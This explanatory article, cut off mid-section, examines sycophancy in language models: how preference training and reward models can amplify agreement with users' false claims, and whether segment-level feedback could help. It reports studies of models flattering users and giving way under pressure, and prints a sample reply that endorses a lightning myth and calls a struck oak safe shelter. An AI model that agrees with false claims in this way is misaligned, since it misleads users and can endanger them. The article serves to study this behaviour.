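# Segment-level human feedback as a remedy for sycophancy in language models

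## Sycophancy, preference training and feedback on segments

In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want to hear rather than what is accurate. Examples range from overpraising a weak poem to endorsing a false statement about medicine. In the narrow sense, the term refers only to agreeing with a false claim because the user has stated or implied it, and flattery and the other forms have separate names.

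Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare complete responses, and training moves the model towards the ones they chose. With segment-level feedback, annotators instead mark or rewrite only the faulty part of a response, which can be anything from a few words to a sentence. Researchers have tried this mostly on faults other than sycophancy, such as invented facts, toxic language and poor summaries, so much of the case for it as a remedy for sycophancy is an argument by analogy.

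For example, a user might write that lightning never strikes the same place twice and ask whether an oak that was hit last year is safe shelter in a storm. A model might answer in three sentences: (1) "You're right, lightning never strikes the same place twice." (2) "The oak is a safe place to wait out the storm." (3) "Do stay away from open water, though." The user's claim is a myth, since lightning can hit a tall object repeatedly. The advice about the oak could get someone killed, but the warning about water is sound.

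### Agreement, ignorance and flattery

Whether that response is sycophantic depends on what the model would have written without the user's remark. If it also gets the fact wrong when the question is neutral, it lacks the fact. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as movement towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief, relative to the answer the model would otherwise give. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, also exclude errors that appear even when the prompt carries no sign of the user's stance.

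In experiments, this means screening the questions. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a dataset that keeps only facts a model judges correctly, then places the same words of assent after a true and a false version of the user's claim. Without this screen, a fall in false agreement after training is hard to interpret, because the training data may have taught the model some facts about lightning without making it less deferential.

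A model can flatter a user without affirming a false statement of fact, for example by calling a mediocre essay brilliant or assuring him that he behaved well in a quarrel. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for a mechanism common to factual sycophancy, over-positive feedback and excessive validation, and found no consistent evidence of one. A remedy that reduces excessive praise may therefore not reduce agreement with false claims such as the lightning myth.

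The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) do not count a polite opening as sycophancy if the model goes on to correct the user. An outright "You are right" often does count, even if the model then explains the user's error, because the explicit agreement is misleading. When a response contains both agreement and correction, the grader has to decide which dominates, and the single grade does not show that both were present.

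A model's silence about a false claim is harder to classify. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 false claims, both on their own and inside routine tasks whose instructions discouraged unsolicited comment, with up to ten such embedded versions of each claim. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims presented alone and 10.0% of the embedded ones. The researchers distinguish this failure to correct from sycophancy, arguing that the pressure comes from the task and not from the user's belief. The result for the user is much the same, since the false claim goes uncorrected.

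Current models give way much more often when the user persists for longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 questions that each presuppose something false. A second language model played a user who never conceded and brought a new argument every turn. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false premise in its own voice as a general truth. Among four commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest collapse rate, at 25% within five turns and 65% within 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 51% and 97%.

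Those totals include questions on which the model failed to state the correct position in its first reply, 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the remaining questions, the five-turn rates are 23% and 48%. Tang and colleagues class the first-reply failures as ignorance, but this is debatable. The opening question already contains the false premise, so some of these replies may be sycophancy of the kind in the lightning example. Claude Sonnet 5 served as the judge, and a human annotator who labelled 50 of the turns agreed with it on 86%. The simulated user is also more persistent than most real ones. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed script of four follow-ups, the five-turn rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 50% to 20%. The figures therefore measure sycophancy in the narrow sense, but under sustained pressure, and they are a poor guide to how often a model would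 fail with the user in the lightning example, who speaks only once.

A low rate of deference to users can also be a problem. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, models that deferred less to users also revised their answers less when a credible source contradicted them, including when the source was right. A remedy has to teach the model to reject myths while still responding to evidence.

### From choices to rewards

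A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a response made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

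where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, and each action is a token.

Training usually starts with pre-training on large amounts of text, continues with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and ends with preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that preference data favour agreement to some degree, but sycophancy may begin earlier. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at every stage and found that most of it was present before preference training. One of its three tests, the factual one, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal. Preference training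 raised that rate in one model and lowered it in two. The paper concludes that a remedy confined to preference training may be insufficient.

For preference training an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. This choice is a whole-response label. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, links such choices to numerical scores. It supposes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

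$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

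A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Developers adjust its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the model. The trained model then gives a single score to a response that no annotator has read. For the lightning response, that score covers the myth, the dangerous advice and the sound warning together.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If nothing held the policy back, it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

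$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over responses that the policy itself writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over those same responses, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. (Some papers write $1/\beta$ in its place, so that a larger $\beta$ means a looser leash.)

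This scheme assigns one reward to the whole response. The algorithm has to infer statistically which parts raised or lowered that reward, using many responses that combine good and bad parts in different ways. This is called the credit assignment problem.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the policy on the preference pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

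$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that training can minimise:

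$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ are the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $D$ is the dataset of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is now taken over the pairs in $D$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logistic function $\sigma$ and the drift penalty $\beta$ are the same as before. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one, with both changes measured from the reference model.

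Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Every token enters with a weight of one, whatever it contributes to the truth of the response. The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, has the same form. Write $u$ for the whole expression inside $\sigma$. For a single pair,

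$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

One common factor multiplies all the tokens of both responses. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $u$ is zero and the factor is $\beta/2$ throughout. The individual tokens do not all move equally far, because a token that the model already considers nearly certain has a small gradient of its own. That difference comes from the model's confidence, though, and has nothing to do with where the error lies. (Weighted forms of DPO multiply the terms of the sum by different factors.)

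Suppose the rejected response says "You're right" and calls an oak a "safe place" in a thunderstorm, but also tells the user to "stay away from open water". The preferred response corrects the myth and sends the user indoors, but doesn't mention open water. The DPO step then pushes down the probability of "You're right" and "safe place", as it should, but it also pushes down "stay away from open water" by the same factor. Other pairs in the data may offset this if enough of them include such warnings only in the preferred response.

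### What each kind of feedback records

An annotator could respond to the lightning answer in any of three ways. The table shows what each would leave in the training data.

| Part of the response | Whole-response label | Segment mark | Segment correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Agrees with the myth | Nothing separate | Faulty: agrees with a false claim | "Lightning can strike the same place more than once." |
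| (2) Calls the oak safe | Nothing separate | Faulty: dangerous advice | "The oak is not safe; go into a building or a closed car." |
| (3) Warns against open water | Nothing separate | No mark | Same words as before |
| The response as a whole | Worse than the other response | No comparison | The corrected version is better than the original |

A whole-response label costs little to collect and can reflect qualities that belong to no single phrase, such as tone or completeness. But it doesn't record the annotator's reasons. Someone who overlooked the myth might have chosen the oak response for its friendly manner and extra warning, and training on that label would then reward the agreement as well.

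A segment mark adds the location of a fault and, if the annotator specifies it, the type of fault. It doesn't provide a corrected version, so the model still has to arrive at the true statement some other way. The missing mark on the water warning is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have checked the sentence and approved it or may never have considered it.

In a segment correction, the annotator also writes a replacement for the marked segment. The corrected response and the original form a minimal-edit pair, in which the corrected response is preferred, the original is rejected, and the two differ only where the annotator made a change. Edited tokens are those that differ between the two versions, and shared tokens are those that occur in both. Writing a correction takes more work because the annotator must know what is true about lightning as well as sense that something is wrong.

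Feedback on segments is meant to identify which words of a response were wrong, whereas a label on the whole response indicates at most that something in it was wrong. This depends on whether annotators can find those words.

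## How whole-response labels come to reward agreement

An annotator who prefers a correction of the lightning myth over the oak response has chosen well, and the only problem left for training is credit assignment. Another annotator might prefer the response that opens with "You're right", because it sounds friendlier or because he believes the myth himself. Training on that choice rewards agreement with the myth. If annotators systematically choose this way, their labels are biased towards agreement.

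More data helps with credit assignment but not with bias. Extra pairs with the same bias only give the reward model a more precise estimate of how much annotators like agreement.

Some methods also improve credit assignment without changing the labels. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that estimates each segment's contribution to the final outcome, rather than making one estimate for the whole sequence. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) presents a reward model that scores each segment, although it learns from annotators' choices between complete responses. Both are general training methods, not remedies for sycophancy. If the annotators' choices favour agreement, a method of the second kind could trace that preference to the words "You're right" and reward them more efficiently than a whole-response score would.

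Segment marks from annotators make credit assignment easier, but they reduce the bias toward agreement only if annotators judge segments more accurately than whole responses. An annotator who likes a friendly tone plausibly would, because a single claim about whether lightning can strike the same place twice carries little tone. But an annotator who believes the myth that it can't will leave the myth unmarked. How much segment feedback can reduce the bias therefore depends on why annotators favour agreement and how strongly.

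### What annotators' choices reward

Sharma and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to measure this. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and predicts the annotator's choice from the weighted sum:

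$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if the first response has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if the second has more, and $0$ if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much annotators care about feature $i$ when the other features are equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

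No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some variants of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. When a user is wrong, the preferences for agreement and truthfulness conflict, and the regression does not show which prevails. The agreement feature also covers true beliefs and matters of taste, so the result does not measure sycophancy in the narrow sense.

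*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), re-examines three preference datasets to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The datasets are hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, which collects public votes on competing models' answers; and Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values. A language model rated how far each response went along with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a sample of 299 responses, its verdicts matched those of a human majority 92% of the time.

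| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in hh-rlhf and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or personal relations, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that annotators generally like agreement and models learn to flatter. Their main breakdown doesn't list false factual claims such as the lightning myth, so it lacks the figure most relevant to sycophancy in the narrow sense.

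The result also suggests how sycophancy could arise without any mistaken labels. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators will rightly prefer responses that agree with them. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Marking faulty segments would help only if the data contained enough false claims for the reward model to learn to distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

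### Reward models and misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. They compiled 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they compared a sycophantic response, which argued persuasively for the misconception, with two kinds of truthful response. One only corrected the user, and the other also explained the error.

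The reward model scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. These results measure sycophancy in the narrow sense, under conditions that favoured it, because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic candidates for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The 95% figure is therefore probably due in part to the contrast between a polished argument and a plain sentence.

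The 45% is hard to interpret for a different reason. The hardest misconceptions are the ones to which Claude 2 assigned the highest probability of being true, such as the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. A reward model with similar gaps in its knowledge would score the wrong response higher even if it had no preference for agreement. Crowd-workers also chose the truthful response less reliably as the difficulty rose. The researchers warn that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

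They used best-of-N sampling to test how such a reward model affects a policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. With N at 4,096 and a policy prompted to be sycophantic, the selected response was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the policy had written a truthful response, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

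Optimising an ordinary policy against a reward model reduced sycophancy in some cases and increased it in others. Selecting among up to 32 responses made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, the model repeated wrong attributions more often and gave more praise to texts that the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. These results don't show when to expect an increase or a decrease.

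### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues supply a condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the same exact solution of the RLHF objective as DPO, in which training reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, the strength of this tilt, so that a larger $\eta$ means harder optimisation. (The paper itself uses the letter $\beta$ for this quantity.)

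Now fix a prompt in which the user makes a false claim. Let $A=1$ if a response agrees with the claim and $A=0$ if it does not. The agreement rate after training is the average of $A\,e^{\eta r}$ over the reference model's responses, divided by $Z$, which is the average of $e^{\eta r}$. Subtracting the original rate leaves a covariance:

$$P_\eta(A=1)-P_{\text{ref}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\;e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z}$$

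Training raises agreement exactly when agreeing responses tend to carry the larger exponential weights, among the responses that the reference model already writes. If $p$ is the original agreement rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\eta r}$ over agreeing and other responses, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Take a policy that agrees with the lightning myth 30% of the time, and suppose that agreement always earns one unit of reward more than correction. At a tilt strength of 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by $e$, about 2.72, and leaves the weight of the others unchanged. The new rate is

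$$\frac{0.3\,e}{0.3\,e+0.7}\approx 0.54$$

At a tilt strength of 2, the agreement rate would be 76%. If correction received the extra unit instead, the rate at strength 1 would fall to 14%. The change also depends on the starting rate $p$, through the factor $p(1-p)$. At strength 1, a policy that agrees with the myth only 1% of the time would go to 2.7%, so training has little to amplify in a model that reliably states a fact whatever the user believes.

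When the tilt is weak, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1+\eta r$, and the change in the agreement rate is approximately

$$\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the mean reward gap, the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. At $\eta=0.1$ the example rises by about two points, from 30% to 32%. Under weak optimisation, then, the sign of the mean gap decides whether agreement rises or falls.

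Under strong optimisation, a few extreme rewards can reverse the direction in which agreement changes. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, earns 5. Corrections average only 0.5, so a weak tilt raises agreement slightly. But at a tilt strength of 1, the excellent corrections become much more likely, and agreement falls from 30% to about 7%. Strong optimisation can also raise agreement when corrections earn more on average, if a few sycophantic responses are so well written that they outscore everything else.

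### Why only mixed pairs create the gap

The reward model learns only from annotators' choices, so the gap between its scores for agreeing and correcting responses must come from those choices. Comparing two agreeing responses, or two corrections, shows which one annotators prefer but not how the two groups compare. Adding five points to the score of every agreeing response would leave the predicted choices within each group unchanged. It would affect predictions only for mixed pairs, which compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, so only annotators' choices on those pairs could show that the change was wrong.

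In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' reward scores equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 73% of the time for every mixed pair, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the reward gap is one unit. This gap, the same as in the worked example, would be enough to move the policy from 30% agreement to 54%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, if the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response, averaged over mixed pairs, are positive.

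Since the average is over log-odds, agreement can win most comparisons without having a positive mean gap. If annotators choose agreement 73% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only once in 10,000 times in the tenth, where the agreeing response is plainly dangerous, agreement wins about 66% of all comparisons but the mean gap is slightly negative. In practice, no dataset has enough labels on one pair to estimate a rate of one in 10,000, so a real reward model may not reproduce this result.

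The proof also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. If the annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds and the learned gap can have opposite signs, as they do in the paper's four-response example. The theorem identifies the comparisons that matter, but researchers still have to measure whether actual reward models have the gap.

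### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions where the user either adds a hesitant wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". They generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which had between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

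On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the average reward was higher for agreement than for correction. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher after "Are you sure?" than after a guess. Since correction scored higher on most prompts, the results fit the preference data better than they fit a general bias toward agreement.

This is an imperfect measurement of sycophancy. The two instructions may have produced differences in style as well as content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would show a gap even if it did not reward agreement itself. Some prompts also contain no false claim, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

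The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling with a separate policy. As N grew, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. In the worked example, if every agreeing response outscored every correction, the selected response would agree whenever at least one of the N did. The probability of this is $1-0.7^N$, or 76% for four samples. In practice, the rewards for agreement and correction overlap, so the change is more gradual. The test confirms the predicted direction, but the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so a failure would have been surprising.

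They also compared that policy with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy in the trained version. The trained model's name contains "segment-ppo", which suggests that its developers used segment-level rewards. If they learned those rewards from whole-response choices, then finer credit assignment did not prevent a rise in sycophancy in this case. Without a matching model trained on ordinary rewards, we cannot tell whether using segments increased or reduced sycophancy.

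### Sycophancy from pairs without agreement

A more recent experiment shows that sycophancy can increase even if the preference data contain almost no relevant mixed pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object in one of eleven ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

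The sycophancy appeared to come from which models had written the responses. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one in the same test. The content of the preference pairs showed no obvious cause. Users corrected the model on a fact in only 11 examples, 0.004% of the dataset, and in none of them did the preferred response give in to a false objection.

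Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the result. The larger writers were usually more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate sycophancy from other differences between large and small models. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

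None of this requires human bias, since the writer's identity determined the label in that half of the data. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem on mixed pairs, which assumes each response's score can vary independently of the others. A real network handles all prompts with the same parameters, so a preference learned from essays or code can change how the model reacts to an objection. As with the models of Yang and colleagues, the effect of preference training depends on the data. In Tülu 3, another open model that Blank and colleagues tested, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate, but the rate more than doubled when they substituted pairs written by the two Qwen models.

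This is a problem for segment marks, because such pairs contain no false agreement for an annotator to mark. Minimal-edit pairs might do better regardless of the annotator's judgement, because the preferred and rejected responses share most of their text, so the policy has fewer differences between two writers to learn. This is a conjecture, and the editor's own habits could still enter through the edited tokens.

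### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons when human choices favour agreement. A supportive response may appeal even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote in their own conversations, is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered.

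In a deployed product, users rate the responses to their own prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a whole-response label that doesn't compare the response with another.

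OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account quantifies how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The behaviour it reported was mostly flattering users, validating their doubts, and encouraging anger or impulsive acts. The episode is therefore evidence that user ratings can favour pleasing responses, but only indirect evidence about agreement with false claims.

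The company's checks did not stop the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the offline tests looked good. The new model also did well in a trial with a few users. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so if users' ratings favoured agreeable responses, a more sycophantic model would have looked like an improvement.

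## What can be marked in a response that agrees with a false claim

Segment feedback assumes that an annotator can point to the sycophantic part of a response. In the lightning response, the size of that part depends on what the annotator counts as sycophantic. The words "You're right" make up about 8% of the characters, and the whole first sentence, which also repeats the myth, makes up 41%. If the annotator also marks the advice about the oak because it follows from the myth, the share rises to almost three quarters, and only the warning about open water remains unmarked.

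### How much of a response researchers have marked

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *TD-DPO*, using Chinese dialogues for the treatment of autistic children. A language model plays the therapist, and the child either gives a wrong answer, such as "apples are blue", or evades the question. The researchers count both affirming the wrong answer and following the child off topic as sycophantic, though only the first is sycophancy in the narrow sense.

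Lai and colleagues gave GPT-4o 503 sycophantic responses and asked it to mark the smallest parts that caused the sycophancy. The marked parts covered 43% of the characters on average, with a median of 40%. In a quarter of the responses, they covered about 21% or less. Lai and colleagues conclude that sycophancy often occurs in only a limited part of a response.

The figure is only weak evidence for that. The rejected responses in Lai and colleagues' training data average about 13 characters, so 43% of a typical one is five or six characters. Even a brief "that's right" takes up a large share of such a short response, but it would take up very little of a long chatbot answer. The instructions favored a lower share, because GPT-4o was told to give the smallest part and not to copy the entire statement. This left it little room to report that a whole response was at fault. Lai and colleagues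 describe no human check of these marks, and they don't give separate shares for wrong answers and evasions.

GPT-4.1 created their preference pairs by turning sycophantic responses into acceptable ones, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. In the training data, the two versions were 47% similar for wrong answers and 26% similar for evasions, measured by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. In the test set, where an expert also revised the pairs to keep the edits small, the figures were 59% and 39%. So even a deliberately small correction changed roughly half of the text. Some of that change is unrelated to agreement, since the therapist is also supposed to repeat the question or offer a hint.

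Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, marked text for a different purpose. They wanted to compare a network's internal activity on sycophantic and truthful text, so they needed to know where each response takes a position on the user's claim. They took 3,480 preference pairs from a public dataset in which every rejected response counts as sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B read each of the 6,960 responses separately and copied out one continuous passage that agreed with, corrected or refuted the claim. Its instructions were to leave out polite formalities and hedges but keep enough context to make the position clear.

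The model returned an exact passage for 6,678 responses, or 96%. This shows that it could copy text accurately, but not that the agreement was confined to the passage, because the instructions required exactly one passage from every response, even if the agreement was spread throughout it.

The network measurements give some reason to doubt that sycophancy was confined to the marked passages. Wang and colleagues selected units whose activity distinguished the marked passages of sycophantic responses from other text, and plotted how that activity changed from token to token. The marked passages fell in the sycophantic region of the plot, as expected, because they had helped to define it. But the activity sometimes moved towards or through that region before the marked passage began, and the researchers describe sycophancy as a mode of the whole response. However, they plotted only four sycophantic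 examples. The early movement may also have occurred because the extractor left an opening compliment out of the marked passage, as its instructions suggested, so that the compliment counted as text before the mark.

Neither study asked people to mark anything. Whether a person could do it depends on the form that the agreement takes.

### Explicit agreement

"You're right, lightning never strikes the same place twice" is the easiest case to mark. To mark "You're right" as a fault, the annotator has to compare it with the user's claim and know that the claim is false, because the same words would be a good opening if the user had said that lightning can strike twice.

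Telling annotators to mark the smallest part can fail even here. If the annotator marks only "You're right" and an editor deletes it, the response opens with "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" and still affirms the myth. The mark has to cover the restated claim as well as the agreement. Compliments need a separate type of mark. In a sample response that Wang and colleagues used to instruct their extractor, the model praises the user's "brilliant point" and then confirms that the sun revolves around the earth. Removing the praise would make the response less flattering but would not correct the false claim.

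### Advice that depends on the false claim

The second sentence of the lightning response, "The oak is a safe place to wait out the storm", doesn't refer to the user's belief. An annotator looking for agreement could easily miss it, though it is the most dangerous of the three sentences. Correcting only the first sentence would give "Lightning can strike the same place more than once. The oak is a safe place to wait out the storm." This contradicts itself and keeps the dangerous advice. If it were used as the preferred half of a minimal-edit pair, it would also train the model to recommend the oak after stating the facts correctly.

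Dependent text that is true can become false when someone corrects the sentence before it. In the sample response about the sun, "this was known as the geocentric model" is true while "this" refers to the sun revolving around the earth. It becomes false once an editor changes the previous sentence to say that the earth revolves around the sun.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, tested how strongly later text depends on single sentences. His simulated users chatted for several turns, shared doubts or a personal story, and then suggested a wrong answer to a school science question. He kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly when asked neutrally, so the test measures sycophancy in the narrow sense. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. For each sentence $s_k$ of that reasoning, he had the model complete the text 20 times from just before the sentence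 and 20 times from just after it, and calculated

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k)=\text{share correct without } s_k-\text{share correct with } s_k$$

A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if this difference was at least 50 percentage points, for example if the model reached the right answer in 16 of 20 completions without the sentence and in 6 of 20 with it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the 101 sycophantic responses contained at least one such sentence, compared with 13% of 408 responses in which the model resisted the user.

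The sycophantic anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way into the reasoning, and Duszenko infers that the model commits itself early and carries the error forward. A language model classified 41% of the anchors as plausible but false arguments and 22% as simply adopting the user's suggestion. An annotator who searched for phrases such as "You're right" would probably miss many anchors. The 509 responses contained 1,462 anchors, so correcting one sentence would often leave others in place.

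This evidence comes from small models (the study used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and from their reasoning rather than the answers users read. In a three-sentence reply about lightning, an error can affect less of the text that follows. But in a long answer, an annotator who corrects an early sentence would have to reread everything after it.

### Silence about the false claim

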